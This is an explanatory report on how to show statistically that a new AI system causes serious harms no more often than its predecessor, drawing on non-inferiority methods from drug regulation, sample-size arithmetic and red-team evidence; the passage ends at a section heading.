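# Showing that a new AI system is no worse than its predecessor when serious harms are rare

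## What a "no worse than before" claim says

When a developer replaces a deployed AI system with a new version, it usually wants to be able to say that the new version is no worse than the old one. Statisticians call this *non-inferiority*, meaning that the new version is not worse than the old by more than a stated amount. This is easy to show for everyday faults, because a few thousand test tasks will produce plenty of failures in both versions. Serious harms are harder to test for because they are rare. A system that causes serious harm once in 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of getting through a test of 5,000 conversations without causing any, and a system twice as dangerous still has a 90% chance. Most of the methods for dealing with this problem come from medicine, where researchers have long had to show that a new drug keeps most of the benefit of an old one.

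The *predecessor* is the deployed version, and the *candidate* is the version proposed for release. A *harm rate* is the number of defined harmful events per unit of *exposure*, which is the amount of use observed, measured in conversations for a chatbot, miles for a car, or patients for a drug. The *rate ratio* is the candidate's harm rate divided by the predecessor's, so a ratio of 2 for a chatbot means twice as many harmful events per conversation. The *margin* is the largest worsening the claim allows, and the developer sets it before seeing the data.

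For example, if an assistant's predecessor causes a defined harm in 1 of 100,000 conversations and the margin is a rate ratio of 1.5, "no worse than before" means that the new assistant's true rate is below 1.5 in 100,000. This report uses the example throughout, and any uncited figures about it are the report's own calculations.

This claim is narrower than the everyday phrase suggests. It is about the rate of harm per conversation, so if the new system's rate equals the old one's (a ratio of exactly 1) and use doubles, the number of harms doubles too. The rate is also an average. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) deals with "negative flips" in language models, which are questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. They can occur even when the overall score goes up. Similarly, a candidate could match its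 predecessor's rate of harm exactly and harm a completely different set of people.

### Counting rare events

Cochrane (2024), in its handbook for people who review medical trials, lists counts and rates of events as a type of data in their own right, separate from yes-or-no outcomes. The usual model for them is the Poisson distribution. If the true harm rate is $\lambda$ per conversation and the exposure is $t$ conversations, the expected number of harms is $\mu = \lambda t$, and the probability of seeing exactly $k$ of them is

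$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}.$$

At the predecessor's rate, the expected number of harms in 400,000 conversations, $\mu$, is 4. The chance of seeing exactly 4 is only about 20%. There is an 11% chance of seeing seven or more and a 9% chance of seeing one or none. The standard deviation of the count is $\sqrt{\mu}$, here 2, so a count 50% above or below $\mu$ is not unusual. A candidate with double the rate, for which $\mu$ is 8, would show 4 harms or fewer about one time in ten.

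The Poisson model assumes that events are independent, so one harm does not make another more likely. This assumption fails once someone posts a way around the assistant's safeguards on a forum, because harms then arrive in bursts. If every incident were a burst of three conversations, the variance of the count would be three times what the model gives, and anyone relying on the model would be overconfident. This problem is also known in other kinds of evaluation. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) develops a non-inferiority test for prediction models with clustered data, where observations come in related groups.

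The model also assumes a constant harm rate. Variation in risk between conversations matters little as long as the mix of conversations stays the same. Suppose that every harm occurs in the 1% of conversations that touch on medication, where the rate is 1 in 1,000. If that share rises to 2% in the month after release, the overall harm rate doubles even though the assistant has not changed.

A count gives an estimate of the rate, and an *upper confidence bound* is the highest rate compatible with that count at a stated confidence level. For 4 harms in 400,000 conversations, the bound comes from finding the expected count $\mu$ at which 4 or fewer harms would occur only 2.5% of the time. That $\mu$ is 10.24, so the bound is about 2.6 harms per 100,000 conversations, more than two and a half times the estimate. The 97.5% confidence level describes the method. Over many repetitions, at least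 97.5% of bounds calculated this way will lie above the true rate. It is not the probability that this system's rate is below 2.6 per 100,000.

### The hypothesis that the data must reject

A statistical test starts from a hypothesis and looks for data that would be surprising if the hypothesis were true. In an ordinary superiority test, the starting hypothesis is that the new thing is no better than the old, and good enough data overturn it. A non-inferiority test starts from something more pessimistic. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the US drug regulator's guidance to companies, gives the standard form: the starting hypothesis is that the new drug is inferior to the old one by the margin or more. For the assistant, with $R$ as the rate ratio, that becomes

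$$H_0: R \ge 1.5 \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: R < 1.5.$$

The developer calculates a 95% confidence interval for $R$. If the upper end is below 1.5, the developer rejects $H_0$ and can make the claim. Otherwise the developer can't make it, even if the point estimate looks good. A *false positive* here means passing a candidate that is worse by the margin or more. Using the upper end of a 95% interval limits the chance of a false positive to about 2.5%, the level the FDA describes.

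The FDA wrote this guidance for effectiveness and gives no recommendations on using such designs to evaluate safety, but the same logic applies to safety. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), whose public consultation ended in May 2026, includes "non-inferior safety" as an objective, which means showing that a treatment does not raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount.

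A non-inferiority result shows less than people tend to assume, because a new system can pass the test and still be worse than the old one. One of the FDA's illustrations shows a drug whose whole confidence interval lies on the worse side of "no difference" but within the margin. The drug counts as non-inferior even though it is demonstrably worse than the old one. The same would be true of the assistant if its interval ran from 1.1 to 1.4. A developer that reported that result as "non-inferior" and left out the interval would be making a true but misleading claim.

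When harms are rare, though, the likelier outcome is failure. Say the developer has observed 400,000 conversations with each version and counted 4 harms from the predecessor. Which candidate results would pass? None of them. Even a candidate with zero harms leaves the upper bound on the ratio at 1.51. (With equal exposure, each harm falls on the predecessor's side with probability $1/(1+R)$. The chance that all four do so is $1/(1+R)^4$, which comes down to 2.5% only at $R = 1.51$.)

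A predecessor count higher than 4 would have given the candidate some chance of passing. Averaged over all the counts that could have occurred, a candidate exactly as safe as the predecessor would pass about 4% of the time. This is the test's *power*, the probability that it supports the claim when the claim is true. With power that low, a failed test is hardly any evidence against the candidate.

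Power depends on how far the true difference between the versions lies from the margin. Nettiksimmons's *Suffering from a Non-inferiority Complex?*, an otherwise clear explanation of the method for software teams at the clothing company Stitch Fix, gets the direction of this effect wrong. The example uses a satisfaction score with a margin of 0.1 points, which needs 2,103 observations per version if the two versions are equally good. Nettiksimmons writes that expecting the new version to be 0.01 points worse lowers this to 1,737. But a slightly worse version is closer to the margin, so the requirement rises to about 2,600.

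### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the predecessor caused 4 harms in 400,000 conversations and the candidate causes 7 in 400,000. An exact test of whether the rates differ gives a p-value of 0.55, well above the conventional threshold of 0.05. If someone reports this as "no significant difference in harm", a colleague may read it as "no worse".

The estimated ratio is $7/4 = 1.75$. By the usual approximation, the logarithm of the ratio has a standard error of $\sqrt{1/4 + 1/7} \approx 0.63$. The 95% interval therefore runs from $1.75 \times e^{-1.96 \times 0.63}$ to $1.75 \times e^{1.96 \times 0.63}$, or from about 0.5 to 6.0. These data are equally compatible with the candidate halving the harm and with a nearly sixfold increase. Because the upper limit is far above 1.5, they don't show that the candidate is within a margin of 1.5.

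Researchers have long mistaken non-significant results for evidence of no effect. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, considered this a far greater problem than overselling significant but trivial findings. The mistake is still common. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 psychology articles that discussed a non-significant result. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treated the result as showing no effect, while only 4% to 8% explicitly raised the possibility that the study had missed a real effect.

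A drug trial can find no significant difference between two treatments and still fail to show that the new one is no worse. The American College of Cardiology's *Oral Rheumatoid Arthritis Trial* (2022) summarises a comparison of tofacitinib, an arthritis drug, with an older class of treatment in 4,362 patients over a median of four years. Serious heart events occurred in 3.4% of patients on tofacitinib and 2.5% of those on the older treatments. The hazard ratio, which is similar to a rate ratio, was 1.33, with a 95% interval from 0.91 to 1.94. The interval includes 1, so the difference was not significant. But its upper end was above the margin of 1.8, so the trial did not show non-inferiority.

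If a developer releases a new system unless it detects harm, collecting less data makes release more likely. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated this with quality scores on "slices", which are predefined groups of test cases. Their candidate was harmful because it lost 0.022 points on one slice, exceeding the tolerance of 0.02. With 512 examples per slice and a single slice, the rule "release unless harm is detected" approved the candidate in 92.7% of trials. With 32 slices, this rose to 99.7% because correcting for 32 separate tests made harm harder to detect on any one of them. An exact non-inferiority test approved it in 2.9% and 2.6% of trials, respectively.

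That candidate was barely over the line, which is the hardest case for a rule that looks for harm. The contrast is still large when the candidate is much worse. For the assistant, with 400,000 conversations per version and exact tests at the 2.5% level, the chances of release are:

| Release rule | Candidate as safe as the predecessor | Candidate with twice the harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Release unless the increase is significant | 99% | 87% |
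| Release only if the upper bound on the ratio is below 1.5 | 4% | 0.3% |

Neither rule distinguishes these candidates well, because 400,000 conversations contain too few harms. The choice of rule determines which version people use while the developer is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues make this explicit by returning the old version whenever certification fails. That happened in every run of their experiments on a small public dataset of digits, because the tests had too little statistical power.

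The error is most tempting when neither version of the assistant causes any harm in testing. If both had the predecessor's rate, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no harm from either in 50,000 conversations each. Cochrane tells reviewers that studies with no events contribute no information about the risk ratio. Such a result therefore does not show that the ratio is close to 1, though Laud, in work on confidence intervals for such comparisons, notes that it may well show that both rates are low.

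With a non-inferiority test, a developer no longer benefits from a small sample but can still benefit from careless measurement. The FDA warns that sloppiness, which tends to make a superiority trial fail, can make a non-inferiority trial pass falsely, because errors often make two groups look more alike than they are. Suppose the developer's harm detector wrongly flags 5 harmless conversations in every 100,000 for both versions. True harm rates of 1 and 2 per 100,000 would then be measured as 6 and 7. The harm rate has doubled, but the measured ratio is only 1.17, which is inside the margin. Collecting more data would make this wrong result look more certain without correcting it.

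### No worse than what?

So far the comparison has been with the predecessor. People also use "no worse" to compare a system with human performance or with an absolute limit fixed in advance, and they switch between the three without noticing. Suppose the predecessor causes a harm in 1 of 100,000 conversations, human advisers cause the same harm in 3 of 100,000, and a regulator allows 1 in 1,000,000. A candidate that causes it in 2 of 100,000 is then safer than the human advisers, but its rate is twice the predecessor's and twenty times the regulator's limit.

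These claims also require different evidence. Testing against an absolute limit takes one count, the candidate's harms, which gives an upper bound to compare with the limit. A comparison with the predecessor uses two noisy counts, which is largely why the interval for 4 harms against 7 was so wide. A comparison with people requires a count of human errors in the same kind of work, under the same definition of harm.

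Engineers and regulators have long compared new systems with their predecessors. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, point to French railway law, under which a change must leave safety "at least equivalent" to what it was, and to the FDA's simplified route for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. They found no formal definition behind any of these notions, so they supplied one that requires a stated degree of confidence that the new system's probability of failure is no higher than the old one's, with no margin allowed.

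They also showed that an assessor who knows the old system's failure probability exactly, and is certain that the new system is no worse, can safely claim only the old figure for the new system. So if nobody established that the predecessor's rate of 1 harm in 100,000 conversations was acceptable, a successful test against the predecessor does not establish it either. With a margin of 1.5, the new rate may also be almost 50% higher than the old one.

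## Choosing the harm, the comparison and the margin

A developer who decides what to count after seeing the results can often find a definition under which the candidate passes. Drug regulators guard against this by asking companies to write down the *estimand*, the exact quantity they intend to estimate, before a trial begins. Under the European Medicines Agency's draft guideline, that means naming the patients, the treatments, the outcome, the summary measure (such as a ratio) and the handling of disruptions such as a patient switching drugs. The agency also strongly discourages companies from setting or changing a margin afterwards, because it is hard to prove that the data did not influence the choice. An AI developer has to make the same decisions.

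### Defining the harm

The harm "gives dangerous medical advice" is too vague to count. "States a dose above the maximum on the medicine's official label" is narrower and will miss some dangerous advice, but two reviewers would mostly find the same events.

Experts often disagree when they judge responses. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to people in serious mental health situations and agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. When harms are rare, reviewers can have a very high overall agreement rate without agreeing on which conversations are harmful. If two reviewers each flag 10 conversations in a million and have none in common, they still agree on 99.998% of conversations. A more useful measure is the share of conversations flagged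 by one reviewer that the other also flags.

Medical trials use a committee to settle disputed cases. The FDA's 2008 guidance on the heart risks of new diabetes drugs, *Diabetes Mellitus*, asked companies to have independent experts judge each possible heart attack, stroke or death without knowing which treatment the patient had received. AI developers can do the same, but hiding the version is harder because reviewers may recognise an assistant's style. Reviewers may also miss more of one version's harms than the other's. If they catch 70% of the predecessor's harms but only 50% of the candidate's, because the candidate's mistakes are better written, a true ratio of candidate to predecessor harms of 1.5 will appear to be about 1.07.

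The definition also has to say whether anyone must actually have been hurt. A developer can see the conversation but rarely what the user did next. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it was distorting people's beliefs, values or actions. They mostly measured the *potential* for distortion, graded by severity, because they could not observe the outcome. That is reasonable, but it supports claims about risky conversations, not about actual harm.

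The developer has to use the same definition of harm for both versions, and if it changes the definition, it has to recount the predecessor's harms too. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures rare events can substantially change its figures, and that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones. In the running example, a broader definition that adds 50% to the count would use up the whole margin if the developer applied it only to the candidate.

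### Choosing the unit of exposure

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Either unit would work for comparing the two versions if both produced the same number of messages per user, but they often don't.

Suppose the predecessor's conversations average 10 messages and the candidate's average 20, and that the harm rate per conversation doubles from 1 to 2 in 100,000. The harm rate per message is unchanged, so a developer who counts messages would report a ratio of 1, although each person who starts a conversation now faces twice the risk. Messages are also a poor unit when the danger builds up gradually. OpenAI notes in *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* that signs of risk can be spread across messages that look ordinary on their own.

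Conversations are a better unit, but a candidate can change their number too, for example by finishing in one conversation what used to take three. Harms per user per week would avoid that problem. That rate would also rise if people used the new assistant more, which matters to anyone who cares about the total number of harms. It is safest to choose one unit for the test in advance and publish the rates in the other units as well.

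### The same users, tasks and permissions

A fair comparison requires both versions to have the same kinds of users and tasks. Ordinary usage records don't provide this, because people choose models to suit the job. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that paying users chose Opus, then its most capable class of model, 4 percentage points more than average for coding and 7 points less for tutoring. A comparison of raw harm rates between Opus and a smaller model would therefore partly reflect differences in their users and tasks.

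The mix also changes over time. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, the ten most common tasks on Claude's consumer site fell from 24% of traffic to 19% in three months. Before-and-after comparisons can therefore mislead. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common in user feedback after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released two new models. They did not attribute the increase to the models, because the people sending feedback might have changed.

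Randomly assigning users to versions accounts for differences between users, but they can still use the versions differently afterwards. Anthropic has noted that people bring Claude the tasks they are more confident will work, so users will bring harder and perhaps riskier tasks to a more capable candidate.

Take the assistant whose harms all occur in the 1% of conversations about medication, at a rate of 1 in 1,000. The candidate is 20% safer in those conversations, but people trust it more and medication rises to 2.5% of use. Its overall rate is then 2 in 100,000, for a ratio of 2. If the developer adjusts the figures to the old mix of tasks, the ratio is 0.8. Which one is right? The adjusted ratio shows that the candidate handles the same task more safely. The unadjusted one shows that harms per conversation will double after release, and a developer who promises that harms will not become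 more common has to answer for that figure. (Some of the extra users might otherwise have taken worse advice from elsewhere, but showing that takes a separate study.)

A ratio of harm rates cannot be calculated for tasks the predecessor could not do. If the old assistant could only draft a bank transfer and the new one can send it, the predecessor's rate of misdirected payments is zero because it could not send any. The developer can compare the two with payments switched off, but that comparison does not cover the product it is about to release, so it also needs to set an absolute limit on the rate of harm from the new permission.

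Safeguards outside the model can also distort the comparison. OpenAI has rerouted some sensitive conversations to safer models. If such a router diverted half of the candidate's medication conversations and none of the predecessor's, the candidate could cause harm twice as often in the remaining conversations and still have the same overall rate of harm as the predecessor.

The developer must also say which predecessor it means. OpenAI measured how much its new model had improved in real use over the version of GPT-5 released that August, but clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. For comparisons of risk, the European Medicines Agency usually wants the best available treatment as the comparator. By that standard, a developer that released a faulty update last month should compare its next update with the version before the fault.

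### Ratio margins and absolute margins

The same relative margin allows more additional harms as usage grows. The running example uses a margin of 1.5. Over a billion conversations, the predecessor would cause 10,000 harms and a candidate at the margin would cause 15,000, so the margin allows up to 5,000 additional harms. Over ten billion conversations, it allows up to 50,000.

An absolute margin, such as "no more than 0.5 extra harms per 100,000 conversations", does not fix this, because it is still a rate. It differs from a ratio when the predecessor turns out to be safer or more dangerous than expected:

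| Predecessor's harms per 100,000 | Conversations | Extra harms permitted by a ratio of 1.5 | Extra harms permitted by a difference of 0.5 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 10 billion | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 0.2 | 1 billion | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 1 billion | 25,000 | 5,000 |

A margin set as a ratio allows a large absolute increase in the harm rate when the predecessor was dangerous. If the margin is a fixed difference, the increase can be large relative to the old rate when the predecessor was safe. In the third row, the fixed difference would let the harm rate rise to three and a half times its old level.

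Drug regulators in some fields have switched from risk differences to risk ratios because the underlying risks kept changing. The FDA evaluated reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, using an absolute margin based on old trials of a similar drug. But deaths among untreated patients were falling, which shrank the old drug's absolute benefit and could have made the margin too generous. For later drugs of this type, the FDA used the ratio of death rates, which seemed more stable.

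If the concern is the total number of people harmed, the developer can set a cap on extra harms and work backwards. With a cap of $B$ extra harms, a predecessor rate of $\lambda$ and $N$ expected conversations, the largest permissible ratio is

$$R_{\max} = 1 + \frac{B}{\lambda N}.$$

A cap of 5,000 extra harms gives a margin of 1.5 at a billion conversations and 1.05 at ten billion. The smaller margin is far harder to meet, because the evidence needed grows steeply as the margin approaches 1. Still, the calculation lets people see what they are agreeing to, and a developer using a ratio should publish the number of extra harms it permits at the expected level of use.

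### How medical trials justify a margin

In most non-inferiority drug trials, researchers want to know whether a new drug works, but they compare it with an established drug because giving anyone a placebo would be unethical. The FDA recommends the *fixed-margin method*, which starts from the established drug's effect relative to placebo in earlier trials.

The heart attack drug tenecteplase is an example of how to set a margin. Earlier trials indicated that the comparator, alteplase, cut patients' risk of death by at least 22% (the cautious end of the 95% confidence interval), so their risk was at most 0.78 times the risk on placebo. The FDA then judged on clinical grounds that a new drug should keep at least half of that benefit, so its risk could be at most 0.89 times the risk on placebo. Dividing 0.89 by 0.78 gives 1.14, the maximum permitted ratio of the new drug's risk to the old drug's.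 In the trial, the upper bound on this ratio was 1.104, and the FDA approved the drug.

This reasoning depends on the *constancy assumption*, that the old drug still works as well as it did in the earlier trials. Researchers can't check this within the trial itself because it has no placebo group. The FDA gives the example of ACE inhibitors, which reduced deaths from heart failure in earlier trials. Those trials took place before doctors routinely prescribed several other effective drugs, so it's uncertain how much ACE inhibitors add today.

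An AI developer makes a similar assumption if it compares the candidate with the predecessor's record from last year. Suppose that record shows 1 harm per 100,000 uses, but better filters have since reduced the predecessor's rate to 0.5 per 100,000. A candidate with a rate of 1.2 per 100,000 would be within the margin when compared with the old record, but its rate would be 2.4 times the predecessor's current rate. Running both versions over the same period avoids this problem.

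The other half of the method, keeping a fraction of the old benefit, transfers less well. If the assistant would cause 4 harms in 100,000 without its safeguards and causes 1 with them, keeping half the benefit would allow its successor to cause 2.5. That would be hard to defend to the people harmed. The European Medicines Agency makes the same objection in medicine, saying that a drug's large effect does not make a large loss of that effect acceptable. For safety comparisons, it wants companies to justify the margin directly, as an acceptable increase in risk.

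The best-known safety margins of this kind are in the FDA's 2008 diabetes guidance, which followed signs that some drugs that lowered blood sugar raised the risk of heart attacks or death. Most of the 2008 advisory committee thought an upper bound of 1.2 to 1.4 on the hazard ratio was reasonable, according to a background paper the agency later wrote for its advisers (FDA, 2018). Under the guidance, a company had to show before approval that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio was below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company would generally have to run a trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.

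The staging let a drug reach patients on limited evidence but required the company to collect more. One trial designed for the 1.8 limit was planned to record at least 122 heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, while three large trials completed under the guidance recorded between 621 and 1,302. The FDA also warned that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper bound was below 1.8. An AI developer could similarly set a looser limit for a small release and a tighter one for full release, and restrict the estimate as well as the upper bound.

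These limits are no longer in force. By 2018, companies had completed eight trials under the guidance. None had found an increase in the main heart risks, and some had found a reduction. The FDA's draft guidance *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) withdrew the 2008 guidance and replaced the ratio limits with minimum amounts of exposure, including 4,000 patient-years on the new drug and 1,200 patients who were older or had heart or kidney disease. The FDA still listed it as a draft in May 2026. The eight trial results suggest that, for these drugs, the burden of a universal requirement outweighed its benefit. They don't show that 1.3 was the wrong limit. The FDA can still ask a company to rule out a particular risk if early data raise a concern.

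### When a total hides a worsening

One of those eight trials also shows that a single total can miss a harm. It compared the diabetes drug saxagliptin with placebo in 16,492 patients, and its main outcome combined cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes. According to *Renoprotective Effects of DPP-4 Inhibitors*, 613 patients on the drug and 609 on placebo had one of these events. Heart failure was not part of the main outcome, and 3.5% of patients on the drug were hospitalized for it, against 2.8% on placebo, a 27% increase in the hazard.

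The same can happen inside a total. Suppose the predecessor causes 0.9 recoverable injuries and 0.1 deaths per 100,000 conversations, for a total of 1 harm. The candidate halves the injuries to 0.45 and doubles the deaths to 0.2. Its total is 0.65, so it passes easily and looks like an improvement. Over a billion conversations, it would cause 4,500 fewer injuries but 1,000 more deaths.

One remedy is to give each level of severity its own margin, so that no improvement elsewhere can offset the deaths. But deaths make up only a tenth of the harms, so the developer needs ten times as much use to observe a given number of deaths as to observe that number of harms. The candidate must also pass the test at every level. An acceptable candidate with an 80% chance of passing each of two independent tests has only a 64% chance of passing both.

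A weighted total needs less evidence, but someone has to decide how many injuries count as much as one death. If the weight is 10 injuries per death, the candidate's weighted rate is 1.29 times the predecessor's, which is within the margin. If it is 50, the ratio is 1.77, which is outside the margin. The verdict changes at a weight of 18, and the data can't show whether the right weight is above or below that. Weighting also makes the total noisier, because a few deaths dominate it. At a weight of 18, estimating the predecessor's weighted rate takes about four and a half times as much use as estimating its unweighted rate with the same relative precision.

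A third option is to set a limit for the worst-affected group. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300 conversations, and a candidate could become much worse for those people without moving the average. The amount of use needed to test this limit depends on the group's share of harms rather than its share of conversations. If these users suffer a fifth of all harms, the developer needs about five times as much total use to see as many events among them as it would among all users. If they are no more at risk than anyone else, it needs 300 times as much. Adding more groups also makes the test much harder to pass. If an acceptable candidate has an 80% chance of passing in each of ten independent groups, it passes all ten only 11% of the time.

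For most systems, the best compromise seems to be a separate margin for the gravest harms and a simple total for the rest. Weights help show how much the conclusion depends on value judgements, but they should not be the only safeguard against more deaths. If the gravest harms are too rare to measure, the developer should say so and look for other evidence, rather than combine them with lesser harms in a total that the new system can pass.

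### Who sets the margin, and whether it should be zero

The developer gains from a release while users bear most of the harm, so the developer should not set the margin alone. The European Medicines Agency recommends consulting experts or patient representatives about what difference is acceptable. For an AI assistant, the developer would include people from the groups most likely to be hurt in that consultation, and would publish the margin before testing starts.

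Regulators disagree about how far practical limits should influence the margin. The FDA accepts that heart trials rarely require a new drug to keep more than half of the old one's benefit, even where a stricter rule would make clinical sense, because the trials would become too large. The European agency says that a company should admit when a trial of feasible size can't rule out an important loss, rather than pick an arbitrary margin it can meet. The FDA may also allow a wider margin for a drug with an important advantage, while the European draft doesn't let companies widen it for advantages they only expect. On both points, the European position is better for AI developers to adopt. Developers expect almost every new model to be more capable, so a margin that widened with expected benefits would widen at nearly every release.

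The case against allowing any increase in harm is strong. The people who suffer the extra harms may not be those who benefit from the new features. The predecessor is already available, so delaying a release seldom leaves users with nothing. Small permitted increases can also add up over successive releases.

A margin of zero requires the upper bound on the ratio to be below 1, so the developer must show that the candidate is safer than its predecessor, not just no worse. A candidate exactly as safe as the predecessor would pass at most 2.5% of the time, however many conversations the developer observed, because passing it would be a false positive. More data improves the chance of passing only if the candidate is safer.

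Someone could still insist on proof of no increase for the gravest harms, and accept that this would block equally safe updates along with worse ones. For other harms, it makes more sense to treat the margin as an allowance for uncertainty, not as permission to get worse. A developer can aim for a ratio of 1 or below, refuse to release a candidate that it has reason to think is worse, and use the margin only to set the largest undetected increase it is willing to risk. Even though no one can prove that the increase is zero, whoever chooses a margin of 1.5 still has to justify the possible 5,000 extra harms in every billion conversations.

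## Calculating how much use must be observed

Once a developer has defined the harm and the unit of exposure and set the margin, it can calculate before the test how much use it must observe. The calculation is simplest when the candidate has caused no harm so far.

### When the candidate causes no harm

If the candidate's true harm rate is $p$ per conversation and conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ conversations is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

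$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors' attention in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero, and said it was valid for more than 30 patients. For 30 patients, the rule gives an upper bound of 10%, compared with an exact bound of 9.5%.

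Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand that compares an old product with a new one. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent (a substance that makes organs show up on a scan) that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, for the new agent's risk, which is twelve times the old agent's risk. If the two agents were equally risky, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients, so seeing none is almost no evidence either way.

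For the assistant, the limit is 1.5 harms per 100,000 conversations, and $3/n$ falls to that level at $n = 200{,}000$. For a harm that the predecessor causes once in 10 million conversations, the same calculation gives 20 million. (RAND's estimates of how far driverless cars must drive to demonstrate their safety start from the same arithmetic.)

Observing 200,000 conversations takes far less use than the millions in the calculations below, but a good candidate will probably fail the test. A candidate exactly as safe as the predecessor would be expected to cause 2 harms in 200,000 conversations, and its chance of passing by causing none is $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. Even a candidate with half the predecessor's harm rate would fail 63% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, the candidate would need to be about nine times as safe as the predecessor.

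The developer can improve these odds by planning a longer test that allows some harms. The table shows how many conversations keep the 95% upper bound at 1.5 per 100,000 for each number of harms allowed:

| Harms allowed | Conversations needed | Chance that a candidate as safe as the predecessor passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200,000 | 14% |
| 1 | 316,000 | 18% |
| 5 | 701,000 | 30% |
| 10 | 1.13 million | 42% |
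| 36 | 3.17 million | 80% |

The developer has to choose a row before starting. If it plans for zero harms, sees one, and then moves to the next row, it gives a bad candidate a second chance to pass, and the error rate rises above 5%.

These calculations also assume that the predecessor's rate is exactly 1 in 100,000. The rule of three doesn't account for uncertainty about the old version, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* lists the difficulty of comparing interventions as one of the rule's main shortcomings. People end up comparing a pessimistic bound for one option with a best estimate for the other. In the contrast agent example, the old agent's 0.15% can't fairly be compared with either the new agent's upper bound of 1.8%, which makes the new agent look terrible, or its observed rate of 0%, which makes it look perfect.

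### How far a clean result should shift belief

A confidence bound does not tell a reader how much more to trust the candidate after a clean test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, answers that question for red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful responses. The method compares two possible harm rates, a higher one $p_1$ and a lower one $p_0$, and asks how much more likely a clean result is under the lower rate. After $n$ independent trials without harm, the likelihood ratio is

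$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n.$$

The odds in favour of the higher rate after the test are the odds before it multiplied by $\Lambda$. If $\Lambda$ is 1, the test left the odds unchanged, and if $\Lambda$ is near 0, the test almost ruled out the higher rate.

Kaur applies this to a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. When the two possible harm rates are 1 in 1,000 and half that, a clean result gives $\Lambda = 0.77$, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely would now put the chance of the higher one at 44%. When the rates are 1 in 100 and half that, the same result lowers that chance from 50% to 7%. A test that gives strong evidence about common harms can therefore be nearly useless for rare ones.

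The calculation also gives the rate below which a clean result stops being useful for a given budget. Kaur uses the term *evidential ceiling* for the most that one result can shift belief within a budget. If a clean result only has to halve the odds of the higher rate against a rate half as large, the boundary for a budget of 100,000 trials is about 1.4 harms in 100,000. The predecessor's rate in the running example is below that. Shifting the odds tenfold at a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 460,000 clean trials.

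The formula also shows that the 200,000 harm-free conversations are weak evidence. If the higher rate is 1.5 in 100,000, which is the margin, and the lower rate is the predecessor's 1 in 100,000, then $\Lambda = e^{-1}$, or 0.37. Someone who considered the two rates equally likely at first would still give a 27% chance to the candidate being 50% worse, even though the 95% upper bound is no higher than the margin.

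When harms are rare, a single failure can be stronger evidence than a clean record. In the 520-prompt test with rates of 1 and 0.5 in 1,000, one harmful response multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54, while a clean result multiplies them by 0.77, which is a smaller shift. When harms are common, a clean result is the stronger evidence because it is unlikely. If the lower rate stays at half the higher, the two results carry equal weight at 520 prompts when the higher rate is about 1.3 in 1,000.

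The boundary of 1.4 in 100,000 depends on the assumed number of trials. A developer that can run a million independent trials lowers it to 1.4 in a million. But making the trials independent is much harder than running many of them, since a program can write a million prompts that are all variations on a few hundred ideas. Kaur also points out that finding no harm on test prompts puts no upper limit on harm in real use unless something links the two. The test could have missed the situations in which the model does harm.

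Skilled testers can provide much more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose an expert team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one only 10% of the time. The team's whole campaign counts as one trial, because each prompt depends on the responses to the previous ones. One failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 9. The fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same at a rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the team would also break 85% of acceptable models, one failed campaign cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and a developer would have to measure its own, starting with a model it knows to be unsafe. Such a test can help determine whether a model has a dangerous ability, but it doesn't measure the harm rate per conversation, so it can't on its own show that a rate ratio is below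 1.5.

### Comparing two counts

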